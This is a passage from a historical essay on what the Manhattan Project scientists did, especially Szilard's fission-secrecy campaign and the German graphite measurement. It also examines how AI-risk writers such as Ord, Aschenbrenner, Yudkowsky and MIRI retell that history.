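# What the Manhattan Project scientists did, and how arguments about AI retell it

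## How the bomb project was run, and how its history reached AI debates

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian partners. Some of its scientists tried to influence what became of their work. They kept results out of journals, wrote to presidents and drafted petitions, and at least one resigned. After the war, many of them lobbied for international control, under which a world body, rather than national governments, would hold the dangerous materials and plants.

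People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the Manhattan Project scientists as the best-known case of researchers who recognized the danger of their work while they were still doing it. Some conclude that researchers can foresee and restrain harm, others that objections have little effect once a race has begun. Both conclusions depend on what the scientists did and what came of it, which in turn depends on who had the power to decide.

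### The physics and the dates

In fission, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, releasing energy. Each split also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, the number doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

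The main difficulty in building a uranium bomb is obtaining the material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety the bomb needs. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about one per cent heavier, so engineers must sort the atoms by weight in enormous plants. Once they have enough uranium-235, the bomb itself is fairly simple, with an explosive charge firing one piece into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium is easier to obtain but harder to make into a bomb. A nuclear reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element, but the bomb works only by implosion, an inward blast that squeezes the metal from all sides at once. The Americans pursued both routes at the same time. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the uranium route cost about three times as much as the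 plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn discovers fission |
| August to October 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt, who sets up a Uranium Committee |
| June 1940 | The engineer Vannevar Bush takes over government uranium research |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an accelerated investigation and restricts policy to a small group |
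| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war |
| June 1942 | Roosevelt approves expansion; the Army begins to take over |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes command |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Spring 1943 | The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opens |
| August 1943 | Roosevelt and Winston Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on atomic partnership |
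| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman becomes president |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders; the Interim Committee meets to advise on the bomb's use and future control |
| 16 July 1945 | The Army tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States presents a plan for international control to the United Nations |
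| August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a civilian commission |
| 31 December 1946 | The Army hands its plants and laboratories to the new commission |

### Money and people

The government spent little at first. Blank recounts in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that the Uranium Committee spent $6,000. By March 1942 the research contracts Bush listed for the President, with companies and universities, totalled about $2.6 million. Nine months later, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for at least $315 million. Most of the money came after that. Ord gives figures of $15 million for the first three years and $1.8 billion for the last three, and attributes about 60 per cent of the whole budget to separating uranium-235.

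More than 100,000 people worked on the project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Ord puts peak employment at a thousandth of the American population. (Ord's figure for the peak share of GDP, about a two-thousandth, cannot be an annual rate, because $1.8 billion over three years is $600 million a year, or nearly 0.3 per cent of American output at the time.) Most of these workers built and ran factories, and the scientists who appear in AI debates were a tiny part of the workforce. Any physicist who objected in the spring of 1945 did so after the main plants had been built and the project's managers had promised a weapon before the war ended.

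### Who decided

Bush, a former dean at MIT, ran the government's wartime science. When he took over the Uranium Committee in 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons, according to the US Department of Energy. The rule excluded Fermi and Leo Szilard, émigrés who were among the first to see that a chain reaction might be possible. They could still give technical help. Both assisted physicist Arthur Compton's committee, which checked British findings on the bomb in late 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum.

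On 9 October 1941, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace and summarised the British case that a bomb was feasible. None of the scientists attended, though this meeting mattered most for their later influence. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further authority. He also decided who could discuss policy. The physicist Reed lists Roosevelt, Wallace, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, and James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who served as Bush's deputy. They became known as the Top Policy Group.

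Bush confined the working scientists to finding out whether a bomb would work and what it would cost, not what the country should do with one. He described this division to the President in March 1942, in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*. General policy and international relations were "limited for the present" to Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Conant and himself, while "the technical aspects" belonged to the physicists, chemists and engineers. This arrangement lasted, in effect, until May 1945. Smyth recorded in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released after Hiroshima, that even the S-1 Section, the government's own panel of uranium scientists, had no formal say in the reorganisation that began the "all out" effort of December 1941.

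Bush and Conant, both in Roosevelt's inner circle, had scientific knowledge and thought about the world after the war, but this gave them limited influence. The Department of Energy notes that Roosevelt and Bush discussed "after-war control" at some length at the October meeting, with no follow-up. In 1943 both advisers opposed a closer atomic alliance with Britain, partly because they feared it would make international control impossible. Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement anyway, as Bernstein (1975) shows in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*. Since even the President's own science adviser could lose such an argument, a laboratory physicist was unlikely to win one.

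The Army's arrival added more levels to the chain of command. Bush had recommended the transfer, and by May 1943 his civilian research office had in practice left the project, though he and Conant kept their seats in the Top Policy Group. A physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab, where most of the wartime dissent arose) now answered to Compton, Compton to Groves, and Groves to Stimson and Marshall. Groves also answered to a Military Policy Committee chaired by Bush. Only Stimson and a few others could take a matter to the President. Someone who wanted to change policy could send a paper up the chain, where Groves could stop or delay it. They could also bypass the chain by going through a friend of the President, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr did in 1944.

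Truman took charge of the bomb project with almost no preparation. As vice president he had not been among those informed about the bomb, and officials had to brief him after Roosevelt's death. Bernstein argues that Truman inherited the assumptions that the bomb was a legitimate weapon, that Britain was a partner in it, and that the Soviet Union should be kept out. In Bernstein's view, Truman did not want to abandon these policies and could not easily have done so. This matters for judging the scientists' appeals of 1945 because, whether or not they reached him, Truman had been president for only a few months and his predecessor had already set the direction.

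### How the story reached AI

Much of what AI researchers know of this history comes from one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a 900-page narrative that won the Pulitzer Prize. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In the summer of 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, described the book as essential reading there. The employees' book club had ordered 100 copies and heard Rhodes speak in San Francisco in late 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, counts it among his favourite books and has said that he identifies with Szilard, who first conceived of the chain reaction and then campaigned to control it. But Bush would be the closer match in terms of power, since Amodei runs the laboratory, whereas Szilard never had authority over the programme and spent much of the war trying to get a hearing from those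 who did.

Rhodes sees AI as less exceptional than his readers do. He told The Information that it gives him a feeling of déjà vu, and compared the fear of it with earlier alarms over coal and the motor car. He thinks societies slowly develop legal, moral and cultural controls on a new technology. Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance of AI going very badly for civilisation at 25 per cent. People who admire the book can therefore draw different lessons from it.

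The book has readers in AI circles beyond one company. In 2023 Rhodes discussed parallels between AI progress and the Manhattan Project in *Richard Rhodes*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The same year, the computer science blog Windows on Theory published *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, which also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

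Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) brought the story to a far larger public, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, at its centre. It also gave writers on AI scenes they could borrow. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, begins with the scene in which Oppenheimer confesses to having blood on his hands and Truman replies that people care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Truman's reply is a good line about where responsibility lies, but a screenwriter wrote it, so a reader who wants to know what the two men said to each other needs another source.

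Scholars have also drawn on the nuclear past, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how 43 works do so. Hatz ran keyword searches of two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed extending existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI.

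Hatz sorts comparisons between nuclear technology and AI by the problem they address. One group covers the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. A second covers international security and borrows ideas such as deterrence. A third uses nuclear treaties and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, as models for international institutions. The last covers domestic safety rules, with nuclear power regulation as the precedent. Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, though whether it makes for good policy is a separate dispute.

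Only the first group deals with the scientists' own conduct at any length. Hatz cites three works on the years between the discovery of fission and the first test: Ord's report, a 2015 study of Szilard by Katja Grace, and a 2021 paper by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on international control. Hatz also observes that recent research has moved on from the 1940s to later treaties and inspection regimes. Popular versions of the history circulate through speeches, podcasts, opinion pieces and a film, most of which fall outside the review's scope. Hatz's purpose was to collect the lessons that scholars draw, not to check the history behind them.

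### Testing a retelling

A retelling, in the sense used here, is a version of a historical episode that someone offers in support of a claim about AI. Simplifying is no fault in it, since nobody can recite 900 pages in an argument. It becomes a distortion when it changes what the scientists asked, who heard them or what they caused, in a way that changes the lesson. Four questions bring this out:

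1. What did the scientists ask for?
2. Who received the request?
3. What changed afterwards?
4. What would have happened anyway?

The last is the hardest because it concerns the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without an action, and we can observe only what happened. Documents that show what officials intended before a scientist approached them offer some help, as do the other wartime programmes. Ord calls these programmes something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers attempted the bomb.

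Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 to learn why nobody had responded to a British report that a bomb was feasible. He discovered that the head of the Uranium Committee had filed it away without the scientists having read it. Oliphant told the influential American physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both pressed for urgent action. In Ord's account, this led to the major American commitment. Roosevelt's approval followed within weeks. But Bernstein quotes Bush writing to Roosevelt on 16 July, before Oliphant's visit, that a bomb would be vastly more powerful than existing explosives and "its use might be determining", so Bush was already pursuing the idea. Oliphant probably hastened the decision, but a retelling in which he caused it overstates his role.

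Advocates of caution and of speed both distort the history. On the cautious side, Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* carries a summary saying that the United States "ignored Oppenheimer's warnings about nuclear weapons" and rushed to build and deploy them. That may fairly describe the hydrogen bomb and the arms race after 1945, but it gets the order of events backwards for the first bomb, because Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that rushed to build it. The article also says that Roosevelt gave Oppenheimer the task of setting up Los Alamos, when in fact Groves chose him. Leaving Groves out makes Oppenheimer, a physicist several levels below the President, look like an adviser whom the President ignored.

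People who want AI developed faster favour the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI", meaning a government-led programme of the kind Hatz lists among current proposals. Opponents quote the Manhattan Project's own scientists, as an essay on the news site Common Dreams does with Compton and Szilard. Some rival bomb programmes were very small. By Ord's count, Japan's grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet one had some 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Yet the phrase suggests a close race in which any pause would have given rivals the weapon.

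## Szilard's foresight and the attempt to keep fission research secret

Leo Szilard was trying to control atomic weapons several years before any government was trying to build them. He conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, patented it in secret, and in 1939 and 1940 pressed other physicists not to publish their results. Writers on AI draw two lessons from these years. The first is that nobody should rely on experts who say advanced AI is far off, because eminent physicists dismissed atomic energy shortly before it arrived. The second is that AI companies should guard their own discoveries, because a few scientists kept a crucial measurement from Germany.

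### Moonshine and ten per cent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from atoms were moonshine. Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) describes stopping at a red light on Southampton Row and realising, as it changed, that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the episode as the story of a problem that went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

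The idea may have come that quickly, though Szilard dates it only to about the time of the meeting. But he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction or how to look for one. He tried beryllium, misled by an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium, and later indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn discovered fission, which made the chain reaction possible, and when Szilard heard the news in January he cabled to have the patent reinstated. He had thought about the chain reaction longer than any other physicist, but foreseeing the general idea had not helped him predict when it would become possible.

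Rutherford's remark also changed in the retelling, as the press soon dropped its qualification. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote it as applying to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". *The Times*, as quoted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

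Rutherford was talking about experiments like the one John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently done in his laboratory, where they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each successful collision released a good deal of energy, but protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* only about one proton in a million hit a nucleus directly. Rutherford was right that the machine therefore consumed far more energy than it released. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in the same laboratory in 1932, avoided the problem because it has no charge.

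The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* quotes, thinks that Rutherford knew this and played atomic energy down on purpose, to postpone a dreadful new weapon. Some of the evidence fits. At a public meeting in 1916, during the war, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But Badash and colleagues also quote him telling an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that there was no cause for alarm: "I sleep quite soundly at nights." He had no reason to mislead Smithells, though that exchange seems to come from years before the discovery of the neutron, so it doesn't show what he believed in 1933. Badash and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that wild newspaper speculation irritated him.

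In early 1939, soon after news of fission reached New York, Szilard wanted to keep the subject quiet and asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi so. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), inverts the figure in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, writing that three years before Fermi oversaw the first reactor, he was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

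The arithmetic is fair, if Szilard remembered the number correctly some twenty years later. But Fermi gave it before anyone had detected the neutrons from fission. He soon set up an experiment to look for them, and by mid-March the Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, enough to make a chain reaction barely possible. One event also doesn't show that his estimate was bad, since one in ten of the things we rate at ten per cent should happen. Rabi's retort holds up better than the moral about blind experts, because the two sides differed mainly over what to do about a ten per cent chance. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

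### The patent and the first plan for secrecy

Szilard's precautions had begun in 1934, when he filed a series of British patent applications. They described how a chain reaction would behave and introduced the idea of a critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep one going. Patents normally make inventions public, but British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the government, which could then keep it secret. Szilard warned officials of explosives many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs and assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which kept it secret from 1936. It was not published until September 1949.

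In 2014 the AI researcher Katja Grace, who was studying Szilard for MIRI, interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Grace published, he argues that Szilard wanted the patent to interest the British military, whose experts would have to examine it, and never expected it to keep the bomb from Germany, as people often assume. That motive is compatible with the one Szilard gave in 1957, when he wrote that he had asked for secrecy because a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions. But the military took no interest, and secrecy could not stop other people from having the same idea. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently in 1934, and that after the discovery of fission Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all arrived at the idea within about a week.

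Szilard's colleagues had better reasons for ignoring him than the legend suggests, because he was asking them to believe in a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought his idea would work. Szilard tried to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one, but the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann could not find the money. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad not to have started the search in Britain, since it might have led Germany to the bomb first.

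By 1935 Szilard had a plan for secrecy that did not depend on patents. He proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He expected little success, because he thought most people would call action premature "until it will be too late to take any action". The leading British physicists thought secrecy was alien to science, and some suspected that Szilard was after money because he took out patents.

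### The cables to Paris

*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, gives the fullest account of what followed the discovery of fission, based on letters and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie (usually called Joliot) in Paris. He explained that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results on neutrons from fission, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in mid-March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

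Szilard and Walter Zinn had found the same thing at Columbia on 3 March, in one afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard rented with a borrowed $2,000. Fermi's group found it by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to go along with the majority. When word of the French note arrived, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission released.

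On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Much of the profession was willing. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

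Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard explained that the report concerned a harmless side effect, neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission. Joliot replied in a second cable that his opinion was "to publish now".

Retellings that blame Joliot alone for the failure of the secrecy effort leave out why the French were wary of the request. It came from two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, not from Fermi or Bohr. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and if others broke it they stood to lose the credit and the money for the industrial reactors they hoped to build. They thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away. They also doubted that papers passed privately around four countries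 would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. At Columbia, the decision fell to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who chose to publish. According to Szilard, one of Pegram's reasons was a mistake. Rabi had concluded that the results were out because a physicist in Illinois already knew them, but Szilard had told the man himself and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He also concludes that Szilard's effort failed disastrously after coming "within an inch of success".

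Joliot's refusal clearly had consequences, but how long a pact would have delayed other researchers is less clear. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this difficult experiment, so their silence might have kept the results secret for a while. But fission had been public since January, and every competent nuclear physicist could see which question to ask next. Ord thinks the chain reaction was very easy to discover once fission was known. A delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

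### The silence of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was neutral, continued. Szilard asked the US government's new Uranium Committee to restrict publication, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose careers depended on publishing. The most he got from the committee's meeting in April 1940 was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

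He had already started with his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably run, and asked the editor to delay printing it. Weart presents this as a sacrifice, but by Szilard's own account he told Albert Einstein that he meant to publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action. In March Einstein wrote about the manuscript in a letter that was forwarded to President Roosevelt. Szilard was using the paper partly to put pressure on officials who had done nothing for months.

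The most famous result the physicists kept secret concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235. A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs encouragingly few. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since the year before, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

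In late May the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner had worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn, in several steps, into a new element, now known as plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, which gave the false impression of an official policy, and persuaded Turner to delay publication.

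Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element before plutonium. They had not seen its relevance to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just found a way to make secrecy work. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium publications, and he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few people, with a promise of eventual publication and credit. Within weeks it controlled American fission research, without any government involvement. When Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, the journal held back the details until after the war,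 according to Inference (2021).

Szilard's ideas of 1935 and 1939 survived almost unchanged in Breit's system, but the circumstances were different. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The request for secrecy now came from an Academy committee and reached authors through the editors, so physicists didn't have to rely on a rival's promise.

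### Did the graphite figure deny Germany a bomb?

Weart wrote in 1976 that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured graphite, got a much higher figure and rejected it as a moderator. Germany then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. On this view, publishing Fermi's figure would have revealed Bothe's mistake. The Nuclear Museum still says on its website that Bothe's results led the Germans to the wrong conclusion about graphite.

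The best test of the claim is by Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, who translated thirteen German documents, twelve of them from the war, and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer. Bothe put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and measured how far the neutrons spread. From that distance, the diffusion length *L*, he calculated the absorption:

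σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here *N* is the density of carbon atoms, and σₐ and σₛ are cross-sections, the effective target areas of a nucleus for absorbing and scattering a neutron. An *L* of 36 centimetres gave an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns. Bothe burned some of the graphite and found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 for pure carbon, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that no reactor could work above 7.8.

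Bothe took carbon's scattering cross-section, σₛ, to be 4 barns, from an American measurement of 1935. The modern value is 4.93, so his figure for absorption came out roughly a fifth too high. The graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons. Burning the graphite should have left the boron in the ash, but much of it had escaped as vapour, by a mechanism chemists did not work out until the 1950s.

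The Americans made the same mistakes. Fermi used the same scattering figure. In the same month as Bothe, he also burned a sample of graphite, and the ash showed less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that the boron was boiling off, but a physicist at National Carbon, a graphite company that had measured the boron for him, told him that this was unlikely. The secret figure of April 1940 was 3.0 millibarns, which is close to the modern value, though Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it through errors in the method. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had predicted exactly the same figure for the German Army in December 1939, so the secrecy denied Germany only confirmation of it.

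The difference between the two programmes was the raw material for their graphite. Manufacturers make graphite by baking coke, and in the winter of 1941–42 two American physicists visited a small company in Pennsylvania that had an unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. With that coke and the highest wartime priority, American industry could make purer graphite than Germany could. The figures below come from Park and colleagues. The boron figure is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

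| Graphite | Absorption as first reported (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected | Boron equivalent, corrected (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American commercial | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Pennsylvania coke, first batches | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Pennsylvania coke, further purified | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected boron in the Siemens graphite by April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In its February 1942 report on the whole programme, the Army acknowledged the impurities and judged it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. Göttingen physicists had already tried and failed to drive boron out of graphite by heating it. Coke was also very scarce because the steel industry needed it. Heisenberg later blamed Bothe and spoke of air trapped between the bricks, but the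 simulation rules out trapped air, because one per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

The silence may still have delayed the German programme somewhat. A published American figure in 1940 would have contradicted Bothe at once and might have led the Germans to look for purer carbon a year earlier, when the Army was less impatient. Hanle did not find a sugar with almost no boron, suitable for a proper measurement, until March 1942, after the review. A former student of Bothe's calculated in 1980 that even the Siemens graphite could have sustained a reactor, though an impractically large one. But the silence did not deny Germany a bomb, because the programme had neither the coke nor, by 1942, the Army's support.

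Ord writes that Soviet physicists correctly measured how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, a journal Szilard was trying to keep such results out of. Nobody who needed the result seems to have noticed it. Ord gives no reference for this, and Weart says the Soviets did not at first take carbon seriously. Both accounts can be true, because the Soviets assumed a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite, which cannot run on natural uranium, and so set the approach aside. If Ord is right, publication alone would not have been enough to alert Germany, since somebody there also had to read the figure and see its use.

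### What the spies took

Keeping Turner's idea secret did little to hold Germany back. By Ord's account, physicists there worked out the same route to plutonium in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and the British did so early in 1941. The Soviet Union was the only power that missed it, even though the Berkeley letter on neptunium was in the library. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943, and only then read the letter.

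Soviet spies bypassed the secrecy that the physicists had set up. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the feasibility of a bomb, at about the time American scientists first heard of the report. An unidentified physicist known as Perseus passed on 237 abstracts and summaries of secret American research papers in the spring of 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, supplied the detailed design of the implosion bomb, and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass sent more information from the same laboratory. One Soviet estimate put the total material at 10,000 typed pages. Most of the spies acted from conviction, and some were insulted by offers of money. Historians often estimate that the material saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

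The secrecy itself revealed a few things to the Soviets. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing, and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Later, censors cut a sentence about reactor poisoning, a fault that can shut a reactor down, from the second printing of Smyth's official account. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and inferred from the cut that the problem was important.

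Breit's committee and the later Army rules were good at keeping results out of journals. That may have been enough against Germany, which seems to have achieved little by spying on the project, but it did much less to stop the Soviet Union, which had agents inside the laboratories.

### Did Szilard reduce the risk?

Before 2015, people worried about AI had begun to cite Szilard as proof that someone can foresee a dangerous technology and successfully act on that foresight. MIRI commissioned Grace to find out whether this was true. Grace read primary and secondary sources and interviewed experts, and MIRI's *New report* sets out the main conclusions. Szilard correctly foresaw the chain reaction, the scale of the explosion and its importance in a war with Germany. His patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print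 and encouraged others to do the same, and they probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone. But this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Later research on graphite supports that caution. But the summary is misleading where MIRI writes that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot refused to cooperate. In Weart's chronology, only the first attempt ended then, in April 1939, and most of the papers that Szilard and his allies kept from print date from 1940.

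Ord, writing in 2022, rates the campaign more highly, describing Szilard as a major force for secrecy who stopped both Fermi and Turner from publishing. Ord also calls graphite a "surprisingly important stumbling block" and says the Germans never worked out its true quality. Park and colleagues have since undermined the point about graphite, because the Germans did learn why Bothe's figure was high and still could not use the material. Ord is closer to Grace on whether secrecy itself made a difference, observing that countries that would have gained greatly from the published papers overlooked them.

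In Wellerstein's account, the most lasting effect of Szilard's campaign was to get American physicists used to the idea that someone should review papers for security. Government officials took over the practice in 1940, and the Army took it over after them. The people who began it thought it would be temporary. Szilard had not intended to create a lasting institution, and he came to regret that it became permanent, later arguing strongly for open publication.

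### Secrecy at AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the graphite story in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which calls on American AI companies to protect their algorithms and models from China. In Aschenbrenner's version, Fermi's silence kept the Germans from correcting their error and put their project on a path to failure. This version matches the one in Rhodes's book and has the weaknesses described above, but the case for better security does not depend on it. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an online essay that cites Aschenbrenner, bases its argument on Soviet spying instead. The Soviet Union had at least three spies in Los Alamos and tested a bomb four years after the Americans, so the essay argues that if AI is as powerful a weapon as Aschenbrenner thinks, matching the Manhattan Project's security is not enough. The essay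 also says that releasing the weights of AI models, the trained numbers that anyone can copy and run, is obviously a bad idea.

This is a better use of the history, since nobody disputes that the Soviets stole the design. But Ord draws a different conclusion from the same espionage. Key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even in wartime and under military guard. A company that matched the security of Los Alamos should therefore expect its rivals to be close behind. Ord is advising people who would build powerful AI first and make it safe just before it becomes dangerous. They would have almost no lead to do that work in, so safety research has to happen alongside capability research. Ord concedes that the Soviet successes depended on an unusual supply of committed communists, and that other countries' spying achieved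 little. If that supply was the main cause of the leaks, stricter security today might protect a lead for longer than it did in the 1940s.

Szilard's plan is a poor precedent for a company that keeps its methods secret. He wanted competing laboratories to show each other their unpublished work, with journals guaranteeing credit and some payment for those who gave up a publication. Weart distinguishes this from the older habit of scientists, who had always held results back until they were ready to publish, for fear that someone would beat them to the next one. An AI company that conceals a training method from every competitor is following that older and more ordinary practice, even when it gives national security as the reason.

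## The 1939 letter to Roosevelt and the race with Germany

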